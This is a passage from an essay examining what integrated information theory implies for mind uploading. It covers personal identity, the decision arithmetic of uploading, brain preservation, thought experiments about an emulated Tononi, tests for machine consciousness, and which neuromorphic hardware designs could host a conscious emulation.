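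Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, find a similar difficulty in waking life. The borders of the main complex (the one with the highest φs in the brain) can shift when different neurons fire, even if the wiring stays the same. If the old and new complexes share units or lie next to each other, the self can be thought of as growing or moving. But a separate group of neurons elsewhere might become the main complex instead. Then either the self stays with the old complex, in which case a person may not be the largest consciousness in their own brain, or it jumps to the new location without crossing the space between. They describe several possible responses, including accepting that selves do not last from moment to moment.

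Moving from a brain to a machine is a much bigger change than moving within the brain, but a theorist who accepts that the self can do the second has less reason to rule out the first, provided the hardware is suitable. A theorist who thinks the self stays behind should regard the machine as a copy. If selves never last, uploading to hardware that IIT accepts is no worse than going to sleep. None of these views allows a person to survive being uploaded to a conventional computer, because according to IIT no large complex forms there that could be the self.

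### Storing a person until better hardware exists

An unconscious emulation might still be useful as an archive. Suppose a conventional computer stores a person's data for 50 years, until engineers can load it into hardware that meets IIT's requirements for consciousness. A subject with the person's memories then wakes up.

On a psychological account of personal identity, the person resumes existing, because the new subject's memories derive from the original person's. Chalmers compares the optimistic view of such cases to waking from a long coma. Closest-continuer theorists agree if the original is dead and there is no second copy. On a biological account, the new subject is a copy of the original person.

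If survival requires an unbroken capacity for experience, a subject later built from the uploaded data would probably be a copy too. A sleeping brain keeps that capacity, because its neurons only have to change their activity. According to IIT, data in a conventional computer has no such capacity, so someone would have to build a new physical subject before anyone could wake up. IIT implies at most that the new subject's experience would match the original's, and only if the hardware reproduces the brain's cause-effect structure. The new subject would feel like the original person whether they were that person or a copy, so their testimony couldn't settle the question.

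Running the emulation in the meantime creates another problem. Suppose it works for 30 years and remarries. If engineers transfer its latest state, the new subject will remember 30 years that nobody experienced. If they go back to the original scan and delete the emulation, they avoid this problem but kill someone if IIT is wrong. Anyone who takes IIT seriously would do better to keep the scan without running it.

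### The same doubt, for a healthy person and a dying one

Suppose that a clinic offers Anna and Ben destructive uploading to a conventional computer. Anna is healthy and can expect another 40 years. Ben has six months to live. An emulation would run for 200 years. If IIT is right, they get nothing from it. If IIT is wrong, assume a 50 per cent chance that everything else goes well, meaning that the emulation is faithful, conscious and the same person. With p as the probability that IIT is right, the expected years of conscious life from uploading are

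(1 − p) × 0.5 × 200 = 100 × (1 − p)

| Probability that IIT is right | Expected years from uploading | Anna's gain or loss | Ben's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | +50 | +89.5 |
| 50% | 50 | +10 | +49.5 |
| 80% | 20 | −20 | +19.5 |
| 95% | 5 | −35 | +4.5 |
| 99% | 1 | −39 | +0.5 |

Anna should refuse once she thinks IIT is more than 60 per cent likely to be true, whereas Ben should accept until he reaches 99.5 per cent. Uncertainty about IIT reduces the possible benefit equally for both, but Anna has 40 years to lose and Ben has almost nothing. Strictly, p should be the probability that IIT's conclusion holds for the actual machine. Tononi and Boly say that IIT can already be used to prove that present-day computers would not match human experience, but the published calculation covers 117 units, so p should be somewhat lower than the probability one assigns to IIT itself.

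Expected years overstate the benefit of uploading for Anna. At 50 per cent, she gains ten years on average but has a 75 per cent chance of losing her life immediately. Most people would not accept that bet. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, 200 years are worth a little over twice as much as 40. Anna should then refuse above about 11 per cent, and Ben above 90 per cent.

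Anna can also live out her 40 years and upload at the end. Even with a one-in-five chance that she dies suddenly and her brain is lost, waiting gives her 40 + 80 × (1 − p) expected years, which is more than the 100 × (1 − p) from uploading now for every value of p. So she has no reason to upload now, even if she is certain that IIT is false.

A scan that leaves the brain intact removes the danger for both of them, though Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could make one in enough detail. Belief in IIT would then affect only what they stand to gain. If identity can branch, Anna might gain a second life alongside her own. On a closest-continuer account, she gains nothing while she is alive, but a stored scan could serve as a backup. If IIT is right, the machine she paid for feels nothing, though it might still claim her savings.

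In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient with hours to live who can choose between uploading and a dangerous brain transplant, either of which would provide a replacement body. On the assumptions above, uploading works with probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the probability the patient assigns to IIT. If both lives would be equally long and p is 50 per cent, the transplant is the better choice if its chance of success exceeds 25 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, the chance of success need only exceed 5 per cent. Taking IIT seriously can therefore justify very risky surgery to keep the original brain.

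### Brain preservation

Neither of these procedures exists, but people can already pay to have their brains preserved. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a reprint from *MIT Technology Review*, lists freezing brains in liquid nitrogen and uploading memories among current efforts to keep a mind going after death.

Cryonics companies cool the brain or body in the hope that someone will one day revive it. Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether enough information survives. The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, quoted in Fortune (2018), calls reanimation or simulation from the frozen tissue that cryonics firms offer "an abjectly false hope."

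A newer method aims to preserve the brain's structure, not to revive the brain. In Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* (2016), Michael Shermer describes watching a team apply it to a rabbit. The team pumped glutaraldehyde through the arteries to bind the brain's proteins into a solid gel, added antifreeze, and could then store the brain as a glass-like solid at −130 °C. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who founded the prize that this work later won, found the connections between the neurons easy to trace under an electron microscope. Robert McIntyre, one of the method's developers, compares the result to a book set in resin. Nobody will open it again, but someone might slice it, scan the pages and print a new book with the same words.

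McIntyre later started Nectome, a company that planned to offer the method to people. Its founders described the procedure as "100% fatal", according to Fortune. Sam Altman, then a start-up investor and now head of OpenAI, was among those interested and said he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

A preserved brain may not hold enough information for an upload. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, who works on mapping the brain's wiring, says researchers don't agree on what level of detail is "good enough". His colleague Davy Deng wants to add to the wiring map the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole nervous system during behaviour. No one can make such recordings from a preserved brain.

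For a computational functionalist, preserving the brain's information is enough, provided that a copy counts as the person. For someone who takes IIT seriously, the preservation method matters too. If doctors could revive a frozen brain, the same neurons could form its complex again, much as they do after sleep. A brain fixed with glutaraldehyde will never work again, so its owner could survive only as a copy, on new hardware that would be conscious according to IIT, and only if a copy is the same person.

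Even so, a dying person who is certain of IIT might choose fixation. If Ben thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will eventually run his data on suitable hardware and that the result will be him, preservation is worth ten expected years, compared with the six months he has left. Chalmers points out that people who preserve their brains must leave instructions, which may depend on their philosophy. Under IIT, people who have their brains frozen should forbid anyone to slice them for a scan while there is still hope of revival, and people who have their brains fixed should ask the custodians to wait for the right hardware.

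## What would an emulation's claim to be conscious prove?

A faithful emulation of a person would claim to be conscious with as much conviction as the original. If IIT is right, an emulation on a conventional computer would be wrong about this. But the original person makes the same claim, apparently for the same reasons, so it is not obvious why anyone should believe the person and not the emulation.

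### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan develops this problem with a story about Tononi. Tiny robots replace Tononi's neurons with digital equivalents, one at a time and without his knowledge, until a computer outside his body simulates his whole brain. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi. He assumes that the twin behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so the twin keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious.

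Someone then scans the twin's head and shows him that his biological neurons are inactive and that the computer produces everything he says. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the view that a digital simulation can't be conscious.

The twin would be wrong to doubt the scan, because it is accurate. He is also unlikely to deny his own experience. Tononi and Koch call consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever makes Tononi say this makes the twin say it too. Shanahan therefore expects the twin to give up his objection to functionalism. The real Tononi would have to reply that the twin is a zombie and has drawn the wrong conclusion.

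The twin's change of mind is not itself evidence against IIT. Tononi would also change his mind if someone showed him an equally convincing scan of his own head, so the story implies only that Tononi would trust his experience over his theory. That would be reasonable, since IIT is false if a conscious person's brain turns out to be a conventional computer. The twin reasons the same way, but according to IIT, his premise that he is conscious is false.

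But he can't find this out. If someone asks Tononi how he knows he isn't a simulation, he can answer that he is conscious and that IIT rules out conscious simulations of this kind. The twin would give the same answer before the scan.

### Ten thousand dollars to be tortured

Next, Shanahan supposes that the procedure is reversible. Experimenters turn Tononi into the twin and torture him while he screams and begs for mercy. They then update his biological neurons with everything the digital ones have learned, and switch the biological neurons back on. Tononi remembers the torture and complains.

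When he hears that his brain was a simulation at the time, he can still defend IIT by saying that he felt nothing, that his memories are false, and that having such memories is bad enough. Shanahan finds it implausible that anyone would go so far, but the answer is consistent with IIT, whose proponents claim certainty only about present experience. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) treat even the belief that a scene has not changed during a blink as an inference.

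As an apology, the experimenters offer Tononi $10,000 to go through it again. This time they will erase the memory before they switch his neurons back on. If IIT is right, he would earn the money without anyone feeling pain, and no bad memory would remain. Shanahan predicts that not even the most dedicated believer in IIT, however poor, would accept.

A refusal would prove less than he suggests. Someone who would want at least $1 million to undergo real torture and then forget it should accept $10,000 only if they think the chance of real pain is below 1 per cent. If they are 95 per cent sure that the emulation feels nothing, they should ask for at least $50,000. So someone who strongly believes in IIT could still refuse the $10,000, unless they were certain that the theory is true.

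### Does Φ make anyone say "I am conscious"?

Both stories rest on an argument about self-knowledge:

1. A person's claim to know that they are conscious is legitimate only if their consciousness helps to cause the claim.
2. According to IIT, a person is conscious because their brain has high Φ.
3. High Φ plays no part in causing the claim.
4. So the person's claim is no better grounded than the unconscious twin's.

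In support of the third step, Shanahan points out that people don't calculate their brains' Φ before they say that they are conscious. He imagines a machine that does calculate its own Φ first. If its parts gave it high Φ, it would correctly announce that it was conscious, whereas a digital version would analyse its own hardware and correctly announce that it was not. Tononi and his twin, by contrast, say the same words because of matching chains of cause and effect, although one has high Φ and the other low.

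*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) traces the difficulty to IIT's definitions. Integrated information concerns only a system's power over itself, so if consciousness is integrated information, it seems to have no necessary connection to outward behaviour.

However, the twin's existence does not prove the third step. Either a fire or the test button can set off a smoke alarm. Similarly, high Φ might cause Tononi's claim while something else causes the twin's. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) thinks this reply may work for theories that tie consciousness to biology. For IIT, he finds it "far from obvious" how high Φ causes reports of consciousness even in systems that have it.

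Shanahan admits that functionalism faces a similar problem, because people can't observe their brain's functional organisation or its Φ. But the first step of the argument requires a cause, which the person need not be able to observe. A functionalist can say that the organisation that makes people conscious also makes them say they are conscious. IIT's proponents need a comparable link between Φ and speech.

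Shanahan's solution is to stop treating "I am conscious" as a claim that needs evidence. He compares it to a magician's "Ta da!" on stepping out of a box. The magician is presenting himself, so asking him for proof would make no sense. This removes the puzzle about self-knowledge, but an onlooker still has to decide whether the emulation's "Ta da!" is genuine. Shanahan accepts that a mannequin with a speech synthesiser would not be expressing anything. He thinks people should settle harder cases by examining the machine and spending time with it.

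### Direct knowledge and real causes

Defenders of IIT can reject the first step of the argument. Tononi and colleagues hold that people know immediately that their experience exists, without inferring it. They argue that even doubting it confirms it, because doubting is an experience. Chalmers, who is not defending IIT, gives a similar reply to such arguments. He holds that people's direct acquaintance with experience justifies their belief that they are conscious, whatever caused that belief. He also thinks that the experience is part of the belief, in which case an unconscious twin would use the same words without believing the same thing.

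If this is right, Tononi can know that he is conscious even though his twin can't. But nobody listening to them could tell which of them had this knowledge. The argument from doubt doesn't help, because the twin would also act as if he were doubting and, according to IIT, feel nothing as he did so. If experience has no influence on what people say, it is also puzzling that their words fit their experience so well. Chalmers notes that, on such a view, it seems to be luck that our judgements about consciousness are correct.

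IIT's account of causation offers a way to reject the third step instead. Tononi and colleagues argue that only something that exists for itself can properly be a cause, and that only complexes exist in this sense. When a person decides to raise a hand, the decision is part of the Φ-structure of a large complex, and this decision causes the movement. The individual neurons do not exist as separate causes alongside it. By the same reasoning, Tononi's experience can cause him to say that he is conscious. The twin's computer contains only tiny complexes, so his words result from what Tononi and colleagues call "dust causing dust".

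Tononi and colleagues accept that one could predict Tononi's words from his neurons alone, but they distinguish prediction from causation. Suppose two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment. An observer can use each fall in one row to predict the next fall in both rows, but that fall causes only the next one in its own row.

On this account, the original's claim has a cause that the twin's claim lacks. But the account depends on IIT's view of what exists, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the theory. It also doesn't explain why high Φ should lead someone to say "I am conscious" in particular. The explanation presumably involves how the brain represents its own states, and the emulation reproduces that process.

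A more modest reply is that human reports are reliable even if high Φ does not cause them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes simulations in which small artificial agents evolved over many generations. Their integrated information increased when the environment was complex enough and the agents faced biological constraints. If evolution tends to produce integration and intelligence together, a living person's report is good evidence of experience, but a computer's report is not, because the computer was not built under those constraints.

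This is a coherent reason to believe Tononi and not his twin, but it assumes that integration is what matters, which a functionalist denies. Albantakis holds that researchers can validate a theory of consciousness only through their own experience and that of healthy adults who can report theirs. On that approach, no amount of testimony from emulations can count against IIT.

### Why do people say that they are conscious at all?

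Chalmers named the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in the brain produce any experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. They say, for example, that they can't see how consciousness could be physical. Saying this is behaviour, so neuroscientists should in principle be able to explain it as they explain other behaviour.

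Chalmers argues that whatever mechanism makes us conscious should also play a central part in explaining what we say about consciousness. It would be very strange if that mechanism had little to do with what we say. IIT has difficulty meeting this requirement, because it allows a simulation with no integrated information to express the same puzzlement about consciousness as a conscious person. It is also unclear why highly integrated systems should make such remarks more often than moderately integrated ones. Chalmers considers this some reason to doubt IIT, but not a decisive objection.

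Other theories face the same challenge. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. This helps to explain why people can report their experiences, since information has to be widely available before anyone can talk about it. But the theory doesn't explain why people find consciousness so puzzling.

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and that we can't tell which explanation is correct. If so, solving the meta-problem of explaining that puzzlement won't tell us which theory of consciousness is true. IIT's proponents would still need an account in which Φ helps explain the puzzlement.

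An emulation would be a good place to look for an explanation of why people say they are conscious. Researchers could trace the activity of every simulated neuron that led to the words "I am conscious", then alter any step and run it again. Because the emulation shares the original brain's organisation, much of what they learned would apply to the original. If the trace explained the words completely, a functionalist would say it also revealed part of what makes people conscious. A defender of IIT would have to say it explained the words but not the experience.

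### A test that every faithful emulation would pass

Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner propose a behavioural test for machine consciousness in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. The test is based on their view that nearly every adult easily understands ideas such as life after death or two people swapping bodies, while something with no conscious experience would find them extremely hard to grasp.

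At the test's simplest level, the examiner asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. At harder levels, the examiner asks about body-swapping, the afterlife and the hard problem of consciousness. At the most demanding level, the examiner looks for signs that the machine has invented an idea like these for itself.

A machine could pass Schneider and Turner's test for consciousness by repeating what people have written, so they would keep it off the internet and away from information about consciousness and neuroscience. They regard passing under these conditions as sufficient evidence of consciousness. Failing would not show that a machine lacks consciousness, since a baby is conscious and would fail too.

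Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) point out in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that this isolation would be hard to get right. One sample question is whether the machine could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, the machine must already know what survival is and have words such as "sad" or "afraid" to express a reaction. A clever machine might work out the expected answer from that knowledge and vocabulary alone.

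No one could isolate an emulation in this way, because the forbidden information is already in its memory. An emulated adult remembers funerals, ghost stories and conversations about dreams. A later article in Scientific American describes a similar problem with chatbots, which acquire concepts of consciousness like ours from training on human writing.

Even if engineers could delete every memory of such talk, doing so would damage the person they were trying to preserve, and the test would still fail. Isolation prevents a machine from imitating what people say about souls and afterlives, but an emulation also inherits the brain mechanisms that led people to invent those ideas. If a human who had never heard of a soul would come up with the idea, a faithful emulation of that human would do so too, whether or not it felt anything.

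A result is evidence for consciousness only if a conscious emulation is more likely to produce it than an unconscious one. Here both are equally likely to pass. Someone who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the emulation was conscious should still think so after it passes, even if a thousand more emulations pass too.

Udell and Schwitzgebel make a related objection to the test as a whole, which they call the audience problem. People who want such a test worry that a machine might talk convincingly about consciousness without having the right internal structure, so they should have the same worry about a machine that passes. People who don't have this worry don't need the test. Proponents of IIT are clearly in the first group. Bishop (2018), in a commentary also titled *Is Anyone Home?*, draws on Tononi and Koch to criticise the test as "purely behavioral".

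Talking to an emulation would still be useful as a check on the copying. If it said that colours had vanished or that it no longer understood what people meant by pain, its behaviour would differ from the original's, and the engineers would know they had made a mistake. An emulation that reported nothing unusual would have passed one test of functional equivalence. A computational functionalist would count that as evidence that it was conscious, but a proponent of IIT would still want to examine the hardware.

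## What hardware could run a conscious emulation, according to the theory?

IIT's proponents think engineers could build a silicon machine with experiences like ours. They object only to the way conventional computers connect their parts. In Scholarpedia's *Integrated information theory*, Tononi (2015) wrote that a neuromorphic computer, whose parts resemble neurons and synapses, could in principle contain neuron-like units that "specify conceptual structures similar to ours" ("conceptual structure" was his earlier name for the Φ-structure).

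Albantakis and Tononi likewise hold that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as people if it met all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. They reject biology as an extra requirement because it would explain nothing further about the experience. In *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, published in Scientific American, Koch also writes that hardware built like the nervous system could in principle achieve human-level consciousness, but that a simulation could not.

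Tononi has since co-written an article in *Nature* that sounds less open to the idea, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi (2026)). The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who criticises the article, quotes its conclusion that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious" (Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*).

The two statements are compatible if "silicon-based AI" means AI on conventional chips, which cannot be conscious under IIT, however intelligent it becomes. The three co-authors also don't share a theory. Anil Seth, for example, ties consciousness to the way living bodies regulate themselves. Fleming replies that even if some overlooked biological function matters, it is far from clear that engineers could never reproduce it in silicon. A consistent proponent of IIT should agree with him, since the theory does not rule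 out silicon itself.

### Five requirements for the machine

The following list is an inference from IIT's definitions and its proponents' reasons for rejecting conventional computers. The proponents have not published it as a specification.

1. Each modelled neuron needs a physical unit of its own. Tononi's complaint about digital computers is that nobody can group their transistors into larger elements with the causal power of neurons and then connect those elements as the neurons were connected.
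2. The units must act on one another directly and in loops. A loop that exists only in a program doesn't count. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) puts it, IIT does not treat a virtual implementation as enough for consciousness.
3. The units must not send their signals through a few shared parts, as the registers in the 117-unit computer did.
4. If a unit consists of many transistors, those transistors must themselves form an integrated whole.
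5. The machine's present state must leave its next state partly open. This requirement comes from the 2025 revision of φs.

The first requirement may apply to groups of neurons rather than single neurons. Tononi suggested that the units of human experience might be local groups of neurons, and that the relevant time step might be around a hundred milliseconds. If so, the machine might need only one circuit per group, which would be far fewer circuits. Reproducing someone's behaviour could then require a different level of detail from reproducing their experience. An emulation might have to calculate ion channels to behave correctly, even if its experience depended on much larger units.

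Good artificial neurons would not be enough either, as the cerebellum shows. It sits at the back of the brain and contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?* (Koch, 2018) describes patients who had just lost a large piece of it to surgery and noticed no change in their experience of the world. IIT's proponents explain this by its wiring. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should break up into many small complexes.

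A chip with the same layout should fail for the same reason, however lifelike its neurons are. According to Koch, networks usually have high Φ if each unit has many inputs and outputs and the units do different things. Sparse, uniform wiring usually gives low Φ. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of theories of consciousness, shows how much wiring can matter by comparing two six-unit networks. One sends its signals mostly in one direction and has a Φ of 0.48 ibits. The other, the lattice described earlier, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

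Under IIT, only the parts of the brain that belong to the complex need physical counterparts. The cerebellum lies outside it, so engineers could save hardware by modelling the cerebellum on conventional processors, as long as these sent the right signals to the rest of the machine at the right times. That would leave about 17 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons that might need physical counterparts. The number could be lower still, because Tononi also expects the sensory and motor pathways and the basal ganglia to lie outside the complex. But he doesn't know whether the complex covers most of the cortex or mainly the back of it, or whether it includes the thalamus. Engineers who guessed wrong might leave out part of the person's experience without seeing any change in behaviour.

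Even 17 billion units would not fit on one chip, so the links between chips matter. The two halves of the cortex communicate through a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres, and cutting it splits consciousness in two. Tononi predicts that if the fibres weakened gradually, one experience would suddenly become two. Likewise, if the connections between an emulation's chips were too weak compared with those within them, the machine would contain several subjects, each with part of the person's experience.

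### How unreliable should the parts be?

The fifth requirement goes against ordinary engineering practice, and the pair of units that copy each other shows by how much. Suppose that both units are on and that each makes a mistake with probability e. The probability that both stay on is (1 − e)², so without the 2025 ceiling the pair scores

2(1 − e)² × log₂(2(1 − e))

The ceiling is −2 × log₂(1 − e), and φs is the smaller of the two numbers.

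| Error rate of each unit | Score without the ceiling | Ceiling | φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One in a million | 2.00 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |

The pair's φs is highest at an error rate of about 23 per cent, which would make any ordinary chip useless. At one error in a million, still a poor rate for digital electronics, φs is almost zero.

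These figures don't apply to a whole brain. One unreliable unit makes the next state of the whole network uncertain, so a large network needs much less noise in each unit than a pair does. Too much noise would also lower the score, because no particular next state would then be likely. Nobody has worked out the right amount for billions of units.

The source of the noise matters too. Digital simulations of neurons often use pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a fixed rule. These would probably not satisfy the requirement, because the machine's full state still determines what happens next. Analogue circuits have an advantage because heat always makes their voltages fluctuate.

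### High Φ, human experience and one person's experience

A machine could meet all five requirements and still be useless for uploading. There are three possible aims, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest option is to build any system with high Φ. Tononi accepts that a large two-dimensional grid of simple elements could be highly conscious even if every element was off and the grid had no connection to the outside world. Similarly, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that IIT seems to imply that a large enough circuit for correcting errors in stored data would be vastly more conscious than a human being. He meant this as an objection, but Tononi replied by defending the conscious grid. *AI and Consciousness* concludes that, if IIT is true, people could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness.

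A high Φ would therefore not prove that an emulation had experiences like the original person's. Tononi links grids to the experience of space, so a giant grid with a high Φ would presumably experience a featureless expanse, which is not what someone would want from being uploaded.

Human-like experience requires a more specific organisation. Many areas of the cortex resemble grids, and Tononi thinks these give people the sense of an extended space with places in it. He expects the experience of faces, animals and objects to depend on pyramid-like wiring, in which connections converge on higher areas and spread out again on the way back. The units for sight should form one cluster in the Φ-structure and those for sound another. A machine physically wired like a typical human brain would have all these features without anyone designing them separately.

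To reproduce a person's experience, engineers would have to match the Φ-structure of that person's brain. Matching its activity would not be enough, because the structure also depends on how the units would respond in states that never occur. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* repeats an example from Albantakis and her colleagues in which three small systems carry out the same function and go through the same overall states. The first two each form a single complex with the same φs, but the first has six distinctions, while the second has fewer and a lower Φ. An engineer who checked only behaviour, activity and φs would wrongly conclude that their experiences were the same.

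Requiring an exact match is probably too strict, because people's brains change every day and their Φ-structures change with them. A more reasonable standard, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's for individual emulations, would require the machine's Φ-structure to be more like that of the person's brain than like that of anyone else's. Applying it would take a way to measure the distance between two Φ-structures, which Marshall and colleagues have only proposed to develop.

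### What is physical in today's neuromorphic machines?

The term "neuromorphic" covers machines with very different causal structures. Some contain a separate circuit for each neuron, while others run a program that represents neurons only as numbers.

Every verdict in the last column of this table is an inference from the design.

| Design | What is physical | What is simulated or shared | Likely result under IIT (inferred, not calculated) |
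|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 2 | Many small conventional processors | Neurons and synapses | Many tiny complexes |
| Loihi 2 and Hala Point | Digital circuits specialised for neural calculations | The circuits, which many neurons use in turn | Many tiny complexes |
| BrainScaleS-2 | An analogue circuit for each neuron | The digital routes that carry spikes | Uncertain |
| Memristor arrays | The strength of each connection | Often the neurons and the feedback | Nothing for a one-way array; possibly high Φ with direct feedback |
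| Living neurons on chips | Cells and synapses | The surroundings, supplied by a computer | Possibly one complex, but not a chosen person's |
| Quantum devices | Qubits and their interactions | Any brain the device simulates | Unknown |

SpiNNaker 2 fails the first requirement. It divides the work of simulating a brain among many processor cores, which send each other short messages when their simulated neurons fire. This avoids one central pathway for the whole machine, but each core is still a small conventional computer that updates many neurons one after another. Adding more cores wouldn't help, for the same reason that enlarging the 117-unit computer wouldn't.

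Intel's Loihi 2 chip and Hala Point, a larger system that combines many of these chips, compute more like a brain than a conventional computer does. Their circuits are built to calculate when a neuron should fire, without running general-purpose software. But each circuit serves many neurons in turn and keeps their states in memory between updates. This saves a lot of silicon and is possible because electronics are much faster than neurons. It also means that these machines fail the first requirement, as conventional computers do.

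In BrainScaleS-2, each neuron has its own analogue circuit, in which a real voltage rises as signals arrive and triggers a spike when it gets high enough. This brings the machine much closer to meeting the first requirement, and it has natural noise as well. The difficulty is the connections between neurons, because a flat chip has no room for the thousands of separate wires that each neuron would need. Instead, the machine turns each spike into a digital message and sends it along routes that many neurons share.

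Those shared routes could have the same effect as the multiplexer in the 117-unit computer. If we leave them out of the candidate complex, many neurons affect one another only through outside parts, and IIT discounts that influence. If we include them, the system may split into separate parts at those routes. Whether this happens depends on how much traffic each route carries and how strongly neighbouring circuits interact. The design is too different from a conventional computer to assume that the earlier result applies.

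A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store the strength of a connection. Engineers place memristors at the crossing points of a grid of wires. When voltages arrive along the rows, the currents add up in the columns, so the array combines all its inputs in one physical step without fetching numbers from memory. On its own, such an array only sends signals forwards, so it would have no integrated information. Its outputs usually pass through conventional electronics before they return as inputs. If designers instead fed the columns back to the rows through an analogue circuit for each neuron, the result would meet the first three requirements better than the other electronic designs here.

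Living neurons grown on a chip already have direct connections, feedback and noise. Koch discussed a related case, brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells. He thinks large, well-connected ones might be conscious even though, without senses or limbs, they could do almost nothing. But growing neurons is a poor way to copy someone, because the cells form their own connections and nobody knows how to make billions of them reproduce the wiring of a particular brain.

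Koch says in *Can AI Become Conscious?* (Communications of the ACM) that neuromorphic or quantum computers could in principle have much more integrated information than standard chips. But in Scientific American, he imagines simulating a scanned brain on an advanced computer, "maybe a quantum machine", and concludes that the simulation would feel nothing.

These remarks are consistent. A quantum computer might form a large complex because of how its qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) interact, even if the brain it simulated had no physical counterpart in the machine. Marshall and colleagues suggest that entanglement, a quantum link between the states of separate particles, could add another form of integrated cause-effect power. Some researchers have begun to extend IIT's mathematics to quantum systems, but finding high Φ in a quantum computer would at first achieve only the easiest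 of the three aims.

### A plan to analyse a neuromorphic machine

In 2025, Marshall and colleagues proposed replacing some of these guesses with calculations. Their essay was one of three that split a $100,000 prize equally, according to the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *Linda G. O'Bryant Noetic Sciences Research Prize*.

Marshall and colleagues would first build a mathematical model of a neuromorphic computer and program it to reproduce the behaviour of a simple target system. They would then find the complexes in both systems, work out their Φ-structures and compare them. They name the BrainScaleS platform as a practical way to run such simulations. Findlay and colleagues applied the same procedure to a conventional computer, whose target system had a Φ of 391.25 ibits according to *From cacophony to hierarchy*.

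The new target and the new machine would both include randomness, so unlike the earlier pair, they would not pass through identical sequences of states. The researchers would have to match the probabilities instead, and they plan to adjust the machine until its behaviour, described in larger units, matches the target's.

Marshall and colleagues describe three possible outcomes:

- The machine has no meaningful Φ-structure. Neuromorphic hardware of this design would then be no better for uploading than a conventional computer.
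- The machine has a rich Φ-structure that is unrelated to what it simulates. According to IIT, it would be conscious, but its experience would have nothing to do with the target's.
- The machine has a rich Φ-structure that matches the target's function. This would be the first calculated example of the kind of hardware that Tononi described in 2015.

The second outcome would be the strangest for an emulated person. The machine might describe a childhood home in the person's voice while its experience contained no house. Only comparing Φ-structures could reveal the mismatch; talking to the machine or measuring its Φ would not.

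Such a comparison is hard to carry out. Researchers can derive a machine's transition table from its design, which they can't do for a brain, but the table grows very quickly with the number of units. For 30 binary units, the full table has 2³⁰ rows and as many columns, or about 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers must also search for the weakest cut and for the best set and size of units. The shortcuts that worked for the 117-unit computer relied on bottlenecks that a good neuromorphic design would lack.

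Marshall and colleagues plan to use estimates from samples, which could include a statistical test of whether φs is zero. But a sample can easily miss the weakest cut, which will usually make a system look more integrated than it is. Such errors would favour neuromorphic hardware, so the planned checks on small networks are essential.

Comparing the structures is a further difficulty because the units' names are arbitrary. Two identical systems would look different if one list began with unit P and the other with unit S. Marshall and colleagues therefore propose trying every way of relabelling the units and keeping the one that gives the smallest difference. Four units have 24 possible orders, but 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so this step also needs shortcuts.

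*Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024), which also combines IIT with neuromorphic hardware, likewise calls computing Φ a significant challenge. In January 2026, Education News Canada's *Brock-led team explores framework for researching machine consciousness* still described Marshall's plan as a possible approach. The team does not appear to have published results since.

Even if the third outcome occurred, it would involve only a small network, far short of a human brain. Marshall and colleagues note that neuromorphic systems are still much smaller than biological nervous systems.

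### What an emulation on such hardware would give up

Uploading appeals to people partly because a mind would become software, which they could copy, store and move between machines. An emulation that met IIT's requirements would depend on a particular physical machine, so it would lose some of these advantages.

The clearest drawback of giving every neuron its own physical unit is the amount of hardware required. A conventional computer with only a thousandth of the processing power needed to run an emulation at full speed can still run it a thousand times more slowly. But if the complex needs 17 billion physical units, a machine with one billion can't compensate by running more slowly, because most of the person's neurons would have no corresponding unit.

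An analogue machine's speed would be hard to change once it was built, because it depends on the physical properties of the circuits, whereas a software emulation can be moved to a faster computer. IIT doesn't require the machine to run at the brain's pace. Its transition tables measure time in steps rather than seconds, so a machine in which everything happened ten times as fast could in principle have the same Φ-structure. Its designers would have to speed up every connection by the same factor, along with the simulated body and surroundings.

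Copying an emulation would require manufacturing a second machine. Technicians would have to measure the strength of every connection in the first machine and set up the second to match. Because analogue components always differ slightly, technicians would also have to adjust each circuit until its responses were close enough. The two machines would still differ slightly from the start, unlike software copies, which begin exactly alike.

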